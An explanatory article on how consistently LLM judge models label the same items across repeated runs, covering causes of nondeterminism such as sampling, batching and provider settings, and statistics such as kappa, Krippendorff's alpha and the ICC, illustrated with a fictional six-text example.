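# Stability of model-generated ratings across repeated runs, and how runs are combined into one label

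## What is a model-generated rating, and what does it mean for it to be stable?

A model-generated rating is a label or score that a large language model assigns to a piece of data. Researchers and companies use these ratings for work they would once have paid people to do, such as marking which social media posts contain hate speech, grading a chatbot's answers or picking the better of two summaries. When the rated data are the output of a language model, the practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The model that does the rating is the judge model, and each thing it rates is an item.

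*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes a rating task as something to rate, instructions for rating it, and a set of permitted answers. The instructions often include a rubric, which explains what each label or score means. All of this goes into the prompt. The judge model replies with text, and a program extracts the label from it.

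The permitted answers vary. *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes pointwise tasks, where the judge model sees one candidate at a time, from pairwise and listwise tasks, where it compares two or more. Three common formats appear in the experiments of Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, who took one public benchmark for each:

- A category. In SummaC the judge model reads a news article and a summary, and labels the summary consistent or inconsistent with the article. One article concerns a white humpback whale seen off New South Wales; its summary has a whale captured off the Western Isles, so the correct label is "inconsistent".
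- A score. In SummEval the judge model rates a summary from 1 to 5, separately for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance.
- A preference. In MT-Bench it reads two chatbots' conversations with the same user and names the better one, or declares a tie.

In any of these formats, a judge model can return a different answer when it gets the same prompt again. A run is one independent pass in which the judge model rates each item once, with the prompt and settings held fixed. A run-level score is the label or number it gives an item in that pass. People who need a single answer per item may combine the scores from several runs into a reference label, for example by majority vote.

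### The label distribution

For a given item, *p*(*k*) is the probability that the judge model, under a given prompt and settings, returns label *k*. These probabilities add up to 1 over all the permitted labels and form the item's label distribution. Each run draws one label from this distribution, like one roll of a die loaded for that item. The most probable label is the modal label.

Suppose a model gives some text a 3 with probability *p*(3) = 0.7 and a 4 with probability *p*(4) = 0.3. A researcher who runs it once will see either a 3 or a 4, and can't tell from that rating that the other was possible. A common remedy is to fix the random seed and the sampling settings so that the output is always the same. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) calls the result "fixed randomness" and argues that it reproduces one draw without making that draw representative.

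The distribution belongs to the item, the model and the set-up jointly. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, makes this explicit for pairwise comparisons: a trial maps a question, two responses, a prompt template and a group of settings (the model, the temperature, the order of the responses) to a random verdict. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, the word or word fragment that it writes at each step. Change any of these inputs and the die changes too. This is easy to get wrong in practice. Yagubyan's main experiment shuffled the order of the two responses from trial to trial, so some of the changed verdicts may reflect a preference for the first position and not chance. The opposite mistake is to count one draw several times, which happens if the system stores its first reply and serves it again. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability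 without Validity*, switched off such caching before they repeated their calls. (Why the die has more than one face in the first place, even at temperature 0, is a matter of how models generate text and how servers compute it.)

Guerdan and colleagues estimate the label distribution by sampling the judge model repeatedly on each item. Where a model's token probabilities are available, a shortcut is to read off the probability of each possible score at the point where the model writes its score. Two papers build on this idea. *TrustJudge* (2025) argues that keeping only the most probable score discards information, because an item with all its probability on 3 and an item split 70–30 between 3 and 4 both receive a 3. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) makes a similar case and adds that the score probabilities are often sharper when the model has first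 written out its reasoning. By then the reasoning has largely determined the score, and another run might have reasoned differently. The probabilities at the end of a single run therefore miss a source of variation that the label distribution over whole runs includes.

Stability varies widely from item to item, so an average over items is a poor guide to any one of them. Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of responses, 50 times per pair, at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini returned the same verdict every time on eight pairs and GPT-4.1-mini on ten. Each model also had eight pairs on which more than a fifth of its verdicts differed from its most frequent one. On one reasoning question, 56% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts did, which was possible only because a tie was a third option. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on ordinary data should be more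 stable.

### Stability, accuracy and agreement with people

Label stability is how consistently a model gives the same item the same label across repeated runs. It depends only on how concentrated the label distribution is, not on which label is correct.

Accuracy is whether the label is right. If the correct score for the 70–30 text above is 4, a single run has a 30% chance of being right. A second judge model that always scores the text 3 would be perfectly stable on it but always wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

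Like this thermometer, a judge model can be highly repeatable and still inaccurate. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judge models in March and April 2026, at temperature 0. The most repeatable was Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, where 1 would mean that the repeats always matched. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, its kappa against those answers was only 0.289, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.875. (Kappa measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.) On MT-Bench itself, Qwen's kappa against expert human preferences was also modest, at 0.406. This was partly due to position bias, which can coexist with high repeatability because a model that always picked the first answer would give the same result on every run. Norman and colleagues showed every MT-Bench pair in both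 orders, which should have split the wins evenly between first and second place, but Qwen's split was off by 19 percentage points.

Agreement with human raters is a separate property, but how much it differs from accuracy depends on the task. Whether a program runs or an arithmetic answer is correct does not depend on anyone's opinion, and people can be wrong about it. Many other tasks have no such outside check. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test for replacing human annotators with models, points out that human judgment defines the correct label in tasks such as rating the quality of a response. In those tasks, accuracy can only mean agreement with people.

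Even that assumes people agree on an answer. Guerdan and colleagues call a rating task indeterminate when more than one answer is reasonable, as when the toxicity of a remark depends on the cultural setting. They therefore compare the distribution of human ratings for each item with the distribution of the judge model's ratings. An unstable judge model may reflect the range of human opinion, but instability alone is not evidence that it does, because a model's ratings can vary on an item people agree about and stay the same on one that divides them.

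Two studies from September 2026 measured both stability and agreement with humans. One of them, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), had two small, locally run models score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. LLaMA, the more repeatable model, scored 23 points above the human average, and Qwen scored about 10 above. The human raters agreed with one another almost perfectly (a mean correlation of 0.967), so a vague standard cannot explain the models' disagreement with them. However, all the answers came from GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards, and both judge models were several years behind the frontier.

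Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, worked on a larger scale and with stronger models. Seven models, GPT-5.4 among them, labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times at temperature 1, under each of twelve task designs. The designs differed in small, defensible ways, such as whether the tweets came singly or in batches of six. The median kappa was:

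| Comparison | Median kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, same design, repeated runs | 0.91 |
| Same model, different designs | 0.76 |
| Model against the human majority label | 0.54 |

The ordering was the same for all seven models. Someone who had only repeated the runs would have seen the 0.91 and might well have done no further tests.

The middle row concerns sensitivity, the survey methodologists' term for whether results stay the same when the prompt, the process or the model changes slightly. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), distinguishes this from "reliability", which it reserves for getting consistent results under the same conditions. The wording of the output may vary as long as the substance does not. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that some papers use "reliability" for agreement with humans, some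 use it for accuracy, and some never define it. When a judge model is described as "reliable", readers need to check which of these the author measured.

### The same rater twice, or two different raters

Intra-rater reliability is the agreement of one rater with itself when it rates the same items again. Inter-rater reliability is agreement between different raters. Haldar and Hockenmaier apply intra-rater reliability to judge models, as agreement across multiple runs with the same prompt and settings. Label stability is the same property, described for the labels rather than the judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, reports on both kinds of reliability. It repeated each model-based measurement ten times with GPT-4o mini to test that judge's stability, and separately examined whether other judge models produced consistent evaluations.

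Stability across runs is easy to mistake for agreement between raters, because a table of five runs looks just like a table of five annotators. The five runs all come from one rater, whereas five annotators each interpret the rubric for themselves. Two judge models could each be perfectly stable and still disagree with each other on every item.

Few studies report how often human annotators agree with themselves, so there is little to compare models' self-agreement with. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched the main archive of computational linguistics papers and found only 56 out of more than 80,000 that reported it. They also had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four tasks, then again two weeks later. The workers repeated their own label 74% of the time, while two different workers agreed 67% of the time. Earlier annotators had disagreed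 on these items, so 74% is probably too low for ordinary data, but it is far from the 100% that most studies assume by default.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) is an exception to the general neglect. Its annotators rated the similarity of paired texts on a five-point scale. Different annotators agreed only weakly on overall similarity, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.373 (alpha is read much like kappa). Each annotator's own ratings were fairly consistent, however. When annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two texts in reverse order, their new rating was never more than one point from their old one.

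The time between runs also complicates comparisons between people and models. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert label passages of three Sumerian myths three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months, and had Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max do the same task ten times each in fresh sessions. Self-agreement on the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.17 to 0.29 for the expert and 0.50 to 0.85 for the models. The human figures come from a single person, and Shvets rightly treats the two sets of figures as different kinds of reliability. A person who relabels after an hour may remember their earlier labels, and one who relabels after six months may have changed their mind. A model in a fresh session has no access to its earlier labels, so its runs can follow each other within seconds.

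### Six texts and five runs

The scores below are fictional. A judge model rates six texts for harmfulness, from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), in five runs. A score of 4 or more counts as "harmful".

| Text | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
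| F | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Texts A and B receive the same rating in every run. The scores for texts C and D never differ by more than one point across runs, but they fall on either side of the category boundary between 3 and 4, so a one-point difference changes the category.

Four of the five runs on text E gave a 2, and one gave a 5. The 5 may come from a misreading of the text, or it may reflect something that the judge model usually fails to detect. Five runs are too few to show whether the model gives a 5 in one call out of five or one out of a hundred.

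Text F's ratings fall only at the two extremes. A news report that quotes an extremist's speech could produce this pattern if the rubric does not specify whether quoted material counts. As categories, D and F differ only in the order of the runs, since both switch between "harmful" and "not harmful". But D's score moves by one point, while F's moves by four.

The table has no column for the correct score. If text A were a threat worded so politely that the judge model missed it every time, its row would still be 1, 1, 1, 1, 1.

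## Why do identical calls return different labels?

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, the server uses them to pick one token, and the model repeats the process with that token added to the text. Two identical calls can return different labels because the server picks different tokens from the same probabilities, or because the probabilities themselves differ slightly.

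### Random choice of tokens

At any temperature above 0, the server picks each token at random according to its probability. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the logits and so favours the likeliest token. Take a text that gets a 3 with probability 0.7 and a 4 with probability 0.3 at temperature 1, and suppose the judge model replies with the score alone. At temperature 0.5 the text gets a 3 about 84% of the time, and at 0.2 about 99%. At temperature 2 the figure drops to 60%. The formula breaks down at 0, where it would divide by zero, so servers simply take the token with the largest logit.

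Many judge models write out some reasoning before the label, and then every token of the reasoning is a random draw too. Each draw affects all the later ones, because the model computes its next probabilities from everything written so far. The probability of label *k* is then an average over all the lines of reasoning *r* that the model might write:

*p*(*k*) = Σᵣ *P*(*r*) · *p*(*k* | *r*)

For example, if a fifth of the model's explanations mention a veiled threat, the model may score the text 5 in those runs and 2 in the others, giving the chosen score a high probability each time.

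Temperature 0 removes sampling randomness, but it doesn't necessarily return the label that is most likely at temperature 1. For example, a judge model might begin its explanation in one of three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first beginning always leads to a 4, and the other two always lead to a 3. At temperature 1, the model returns a 3 with probability 0.6. At temperature 0, it always chooses the first beginning because that is the most likely one, so every run returns a 4.

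Fixing the random seed is another way to make the draws repeat. The seed is the starting value from which a computer generates "random" numbers, so the same seed gives the same numbers. The tokens will match too, but only if the probabilities are the same on both calls.

### Different arithmetic at temperature 0

At temperature 0, a model doesn't choose its words at random, yet hosted models still return different texts for the same prompt. The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, so they round after each addition, and the order of addition can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 makes 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it at 1,000. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in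 LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a more extreme example in which eight numbers that should add up to exactly 0 gave 102 different totals, depending on their order.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that parallel hardware, which engineers often cite, does not explain why the order of addition changes between identical calls to a language model. A graphics chip has many cores working at once, and the total could differ each time if the chip added their results in the order they finished. But the programs that do this arithmetic mostly avoid adding results that way. When the lab's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a chip, they got the same result every time, down to the last bit.

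They attribute the differences to the batch, the set of requests from many users that a server processes together at a given moment. When the batch is large, each core can do all the additions for one piece of the work. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the program splits one long sum among several cores and then adds up the partial sums. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The number of other people using the server therefore affects the logits for a request, though none of the content of their requests does. The server would compute the same numbers again if it received exactly the same batch, but a user can't control who else is sending requests.

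Batch invariance means that the numbers computed for a request do not depend on which other requests share its batch. To achieve it, engineers have to fix the order of addition in three operations: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones. Attention is the hardest because its order of addition can also depend on how the server splits a long prompt and how much of that prompt is already in memory from an earlier request. This probably matters for judge models, since thousands of prompts may begin with the same rubric. The remedy is to split the work into pieces of a fixed size, so that 1,000 stored tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is.

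To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The replies included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Rounding errors are tiny, so they could change this choice only because the two continuations were almost equally likely. With batch-invariant arithmetic, all 1,000 replies were the same.

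The 80 outputs were texts rather than choices from a few permitted labels, and two explanations can differ in wording but end in the same score. But a judge model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning has many more possible near-ties between candidate tokens than one that writes only "3", and any of them can change the rest of the explanation.

The fix makes the server slower. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds on a standard server, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, published the same month, describes a faster implementation in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. The new mode was about 34% slower than normal mode on average. In one test, 50 trials at temperature 0 produced up to 18 distinct outputs in normal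 mode and only one in the new mode. LMSYS still recommended the new mode mainly for debugging and for work that must be reproducible, so a commercial provider has an obvious reason to leave it off.

### Changes behind a fixed model name

A provider can also change what it runs under the same name. Some names are pointers that the provider moves to a newer model when it likes. A name with a date in it normally keeps the same weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, but the hardware and software around them can still change. Anthropic warns its users that this can produce "minor differences in observable behavior". (What happens to labels when the model itself changes is a separate problem, and a larger one.)

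In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent a judge model 100 requests, each to rank ten candidate solutions to an arithmetic problem. A day later they sent byte-identical requests, and only 78 of the 100 rankings came back unchanged, short of the 99% pass mark they had set in advance. The model name and all other system information the provider returned were the same on both days. They named the problem "overnight drift" and at first blamed the provider.

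They then tested that explanation by sending the 100 requests to the same dated version of Qwen3.7-plus five times a day on two days, at least two hours apart, and comparing every run with every other. If something had changed overnight, runs from different days should have matched less often than runs from the same day. The median share of identical rankings was 0.805 within a day and 0.800 across days. A repeat over five more days in August 2026 gave 0.815 and 0.810. The rankings therefore already varied within a single day, and comparing runs from different days showed no measurable additional variation.

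This rules out the provider as the cause only for the days that Zhu and Zhang sampled. In the August repeat, the median agreement within a day ranged from 0.780 to 0.825, and nothing they recorded would have predicted which day would have the lowest agreement.

They ran the same test with models from four providers. For each, agreement across days was within 0.005 of agreement within a day.

| Model | Median share of identical rankings, same day | Fingerprint returned by the provider |
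|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.879 | One constant value |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 0.850 | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7-plus (Alibaba) | 0.775 | None |
| Mistral Small | 0.740 | None |

The last column shows the fingerprint, an identifier that some providers attach to each reply so that users can notice changes in the system behind it. It was little help in predicting stability. Pairs of GPT-4.1 replies with the same fingerprint matched slightly less often than pairs with different ones (0.854 against 0.884), and DeepSeek's rankings changed about one time in eight while its fingerprint stayed constant.

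Researchers can remove the provider as a factor by running an open-weight model on their own machine. Zhu and Zhang did this with vLLM, another open-source program for running models, in its batch-invariant mode. When the server was otherwise idle, 1.28% of rankings differed between two passes. When eight other streams of requests ran in the background, 10.75% differed, in the same range as the commercial services. Both figures exclude malformed replies, and counting those as disagreements raises them to 7.2% and 17%.

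This result doesn't fit easily with the batching explanation. Load should not affect the output of a batch-invariant server, so something in this one must still have depended on load. Zhu and Zhang tested a single model on one type of graphics card, and they don't identify what that was. They conclude that a busy server is enough to produce instability of this size, but they explicitly do not claim that batching causes it at the four providers. A batch-invariant mode is therefore worth testing under realistic load.

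### Items near a boundary

The disagreement rate of around 20% on identical requests comes from a task that was close to a worst case, because a ranking of ten solutions counts as changed if any two neighbours swap places. In half of the 22 rankings that differed in the first replay, one such swap was the only change. Agreement between the same replays is much higher under looser measures.

Many of the solutions were also nearly impossible to tell apart. In an earlier stage of the project, Zhu and Zhang had the judge model give each of four solutions a probability of being correct. These probabilities were quite stable, and a repeat typically changed a difference in the underlying reading by only about 0.007. But in a typical task the two closest solutions were 0.0000000003 apart. A repeat could therefore change the order of the solutions while leaving every probability almost the same, and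 the median rank correlation between the first and second orderings was 0.40. Only 16% of the tasks had both right and wrong solutions, so the rest had no correct order.

When a program turns a continuous quantity into a discrete label, a small shift in the quantity changes the label only for items near the boundary. The clearest evidence comes from decision models, a recent kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested one of these, Jev, on students' chemistry answers. For each of 819 pairs of an answer and a rubric criterion, Jev returned the probability that the answer met the criterion, and a probability above one half counted as "met". Over five passes, about 3% of the pairs changed verdict, all of them with a mean probability within 0.1 of one half.

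Jev also did little better than chance on those pairs. On a larger set of 8,392 pairs from the same source, 46% of its verdicts were wrong when the probability was within 0.1 of one half, compared with fewer than 10% when it was at least 0.4 away.

The results of *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) can be used to estimate how close to one half an item's probability must be for its label to flip between calls. In October 2026, the study had five decision models judge 50 pairs of answers twice. Four of the models made the same decision every time, and the fifth did so on 96% of the pairs. Jev's probabilities moved by 0.014 on average between the two calls, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.012 if the noise follows a normal curve. An item with a true mean of 0.51 would then fall below one half in about a fifth of calls, and an item at 0.53 in fewer than one in a hundred. But the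 largest movement among the 50 pairs was 0.07, which is more than a normal curve of that width would plausibly produce. Occasional large jumps mean that labels can flip farther from one half than this calculation implies, which is consistent with how far out Rao and Callison-Burch found flips.

The finding about Jev should not be applied to language models that sample their answers. Jev's verdict depends on whether its probability is above or below one half, whereas a judge model at temperature 1 draws its label at random. If "met" has probability 0.8, one call in five returns "not met" on average, even with perfectly repeatable arithmetic. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the language models in the same study, ran at temperature 1 because OpenAI allows no other value for it. Its repeated labels matched on 71 of 82 pairs.

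High confidence doesn't reliably indicate stability either. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared verdicts on pairs of answers before and after swapping the order of the answers. All 23 of GPT-6's changed verdicts had confidence below 0.9, but 64% of Gemini 3 Flash's and 70% of Qwen3.5's had confidence of 0.9 or above. Swapping the answers changes the prompt, so these are not flips between identical calls, but they show that some judge models can be confident in a verdict that changes when the answers are reordered.

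Researchers also add boundaries when they process the scores. For example, rounding to the nearest whole number turns an average of 3.49 into 3 and 3.51 into 4, so a difference of 0.02 becomes a whole point.

### Which settings users still control

Setting the temperature to 0 used to be the standard first step towards stable labels, but several current models no longer allow it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from their requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so their users can control the temperature or have the model reason first, but not both. The same rule applies to token probabilities, so users can't read the label distribution from a single call while the model is reasoning.

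Anthropic returns an error when a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 sets a non-default temperature. Norman and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 in spring 2026, and nobody can repeat that part of their study on either later version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently still accepts other temperatures, since Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) mention requests that use them. Its successor does not, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models, drops the setting without returning an error.

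Google's models also differ in how they handle temperature. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* includes sample code that sets temperature 0 and a seed for Gemini 3.5 Flash. But Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept a temperature and ignore it, as the software developer Vincent Schmalbach reported from Google's migration guide in July 2026. An ignored setting is worse for research than an error message, because a researcher may send temperature 0, get normal-looking replies and wrongly report that the model ran at 0. Rao and Callison-Burch list Gemini 3.8 Flash as running at temperature 0, which would be incorrect if that model ignores the setting as 3.6 Flash does.

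Setting a seed gives even less assurance that identical calls will return the same label. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page marks the seed as deprecated and states that "Determinism is not guaranteed". In 2025, Google Cloud's documentation promised only a "best effort" to return the same response. A seed repeats the random draws, but the arithmetic can still vary with how the server batches requests, so neither company could promise much more without batch-invariant servers.

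The documentation is sometimes wrong, too. Zhu and Zhang checked how providers handled each setting and found four contradictions between documented and actual behaviour. One service rejected requests that contained a seed, although its documentation listed the seed as ignored. Another provider rejected temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6. Detecting a setting that is accepted but has no effect requires repeated calls, since a few trial requests will expose only rejections.

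People who run open-weight models themselves can control both the random seed and the effect of batching. SGLang lets them set a seed for each request, and combining this with its batch-invariant mode makes sampling repeatable even above temperature 0. They can then vary the seed to sample the label distribution and later reproduce any single run.

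## How is label stability measured?

The simplest measure of label stability is the share of items that received the same label in every run. For the six fictional texts it is 2 out of 6, because only A and B never changed. This share is easy to explain, but it doesn't distinguish a text that changed once in five runs from one that split 3–2. It also falls as the number of runs grows, so it means little unless the author also reports that number. If an item's modal label has a probability of 0.9 and one other label takes the rest, three runs all agree 73% of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35% of the time.

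### Measures for a single item

Let *R* be the number of runs and *n*ₖ the number of runs that gave an item label *k*. The flip rate, as Yagubyan defines it, is

flip rate = 1 − max(*n*ₖ) / *R*

Text D got a 4 three times and a 3 twice, so its flip rate is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

The flip rate ignores how the minority runs are spread over the other labels. Entropy takes this into account. With *p*ₖ = *n*ₖ / *R*, it is

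*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

and its unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree, 1 when they split evenly between two labels and about 1.58 when they split evenly among three. Suppose 60% of the runs give an item a 3. If the other 40% all give it a 4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If half of them give it a 2 instead, the entropy rises to 1.37, while the flip rate stays at 0.4.

Pairwise agreement is the chance that two of the item's runs, picked at random, gave the same label:

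agreement = Σₖ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*R*(*R* − 1))

Five runs make ten pairs. For text D, three pairs of 4s and one pair of 3s match, so the agreement is 0.4.

| Text | Scores | Flip rate | Entropy (bits) | Pairwise agreement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 5 5 5 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 3 3 4 3 3 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 4 3 4 3 4 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
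| E | 2 2 5 2 2 | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| F | 1 5 1 5 5 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Mean | | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.667 | 1.183 |

Flip rate, entropy and agreement work for any kind of label because they depend only on whether two labels are the same. For the same reason, they can't distinguish D from F. Variance can, but it requires numeric scores whose differences are meaningful.

"Flip rate" has more than one definition. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) appears to use it for the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 1 minus the pairwise agreement. Text D would then have a flip rate of 0.6 instead of 0.4, so flip rates from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

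### Agreement beyond chance

The average pairwise agreement of 0.667 is hard to judge without knowing how often the runs would have agreed by luck. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss published in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (*A*ₒ − *A*ₑ) / (1 − *A*ₑ)

Here *A*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *A*ₑ is the agreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the items. *A*ₑ comes from pooling all 30 scores. The labels 1 to 5 occur 7, 4, 6, 4 and 9 times, so two random draws match with probability (7² + 4² + 6² + 4² + 9²) / 30² = 0.22. Kappa is then (0.667 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.573, which means the agreement beyond chance was 57% of the maximum possible.

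Chance agreement is higher when there are fewer labels. Suppose a researcher reduces the same scores to "harmful" (4 or 5) and "not harmful". Pairwise agreement on these six texts happens to stay at 0.667, but two random draws from the pool now match 51% of the time, so kappa drops to 0.321.

Raw agreement can also look high when one label is much more common than the others. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a task with two labels, one of which covers 95% of the items. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the items, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

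When one label is rare, kappa can be low even for a judge model that rarely changes its labels. If 5% of posts get the label "hateful" and pairs of runs agree on 95% of posts, kappa is only 0.47. With evenly balanced labels, the same agreement would give 0.90. Because the runs in the first case disagree on as many posts as get the "hateful" label, a post that one run marks as hateful has only a 50% chance of getting the same label in the next run. Anyone looking for hateful posts needs to know this, and the 95% agreement rate doesn't show it. That rate is enough for someone who only wants to know how many labels would change on a rerun.

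### When some disagreements are larger than others

Kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5. Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher choose how much each disagreement counts. Its general form, in Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two scores of the same item, and *D*ₑ the average disagreement between two scores from the whole pool.

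For nominal labels, which have no order, every disagreement counts as 1. On the six texts, *D*ₒ is 0.333 and *D*ₑ is 0.807, so alpha is 0.587. Alpha is slightly higher than kappa because *D*ₑ is based on drawing two of the 30 scores without replacement, while kappa's chance agreement is based on drawing with replacement. With thousands of scores, the two are practically equal.

For ordinal labels, which have an order but no fixed distances, the disagreement between two labels depends on how many scores lie between them. This number is the count of all scores from one label through the other, minus half of those at the two ends, and the disagreement is its square. Between 3 and 4 this gives (10 − 5)² = 25, and between 1 and 5 it gives (30 − 8)² = 484. Each disagreement about text F therefore weighs about 19 times as much as one about text D, and alpha falls to 0.519. For interval labels, which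 are equally spaced, the disagreement is the squared difference between the two labels, so alpha is 0.520.

Ordinal distances can also raise alpha. Without texts E and F, all the remaining disagreements are between neighbouring scores, and alpha is 0.681 with nominal distances and 0.905 with ordinal ones. In Krippendorff's example, where four observers mostly disagree by one step, alpha is 0.743 with nominal distances, 0.815 with ordinal and 0.849 with interval.

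The choice of distance should depend on what the labels mean. Haldar and Hockenmaier used nominal distances for the labels "consistent" and "inconsistent", and ordinal distances for scores from 1 to 5. They also treated preferences between two chatbots as ordinal, with a tie in the middle, so a switch from one chatbot to the other counts as a larger disagreement than a switch from one chatbot to a tie. Interval distances assume that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which few rubrics guarantee.

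Alpha can also handle missing labels, which is useful when some of a judge model's replies contain no valid label. The calculation leaves out any item with only one valid score, since there is no other score to compare it with.

### The share of variance that comes from the items

For numeric scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. In its simplest version, which Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, derive step by step, each score is the sum of an overall mean, the item's own deviation from that mean, and noise. If the deviations have variance σ²ᵢₜₑₘ and the noise has variance σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ,

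ICC = σ²ᵢₜₑₘ / (σ²ᵢₜₑₘ + σ²ₙₒᵢₛₑ)

To estimate this, a researcher needs two numbers. The mean square within items, MSW, is the average of the variances in the table's last column, 1.183. The mean square between items, MSB, is the variance of the items' average scores times the number of runs. The six averages are 1, 5, 3.2, 3.6, 2.6 and 3.4, their variance is 1.723, and five times that is 8.613. The ICC of a single run is then

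(MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (*R* − 1) · MSW) = 7.430 / 13.347 = 0.557

A second formula gives the ICC of the average of all five runs:

(MSB − MSW) / MSB = 7.430 / 8.613 = 0.863

The single-run figure estimates how strongly one run's scores would correlate with another's. The five-run figure does the same for the averages of two separate sets of five runs.

The ICC is calculated from squared deviations, so it is very sensitive to large jumps in ratings between runs. Text F alone accounts for two thirds of the variation within items, and without it the single-run ICC would be 0.816.

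The ICC also depends on how much the items in the dataset differ. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, warn that a low value may only mean that the items were too alike. If a judge model's noise has a variance of 0.25, its ICC is 0.8 on answers that range from terrible to excellent (true variance 1), but 0.5 on uniformly good answers (true variance 0.25). Similarly, Stanford AIMS Lab notes that a benchmark can be highly reliable overall but very unreliable among the strongest models, which may be the ones people want to tell apart.

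It therefore helps to report the typical noise in scale points alongside the ICC. The noise figure does not depend on how much the items differ. For the six texts, it is the square root of 1.183, or about 1.1 points on a five-point scale.

### Variants of the ICC in published papers

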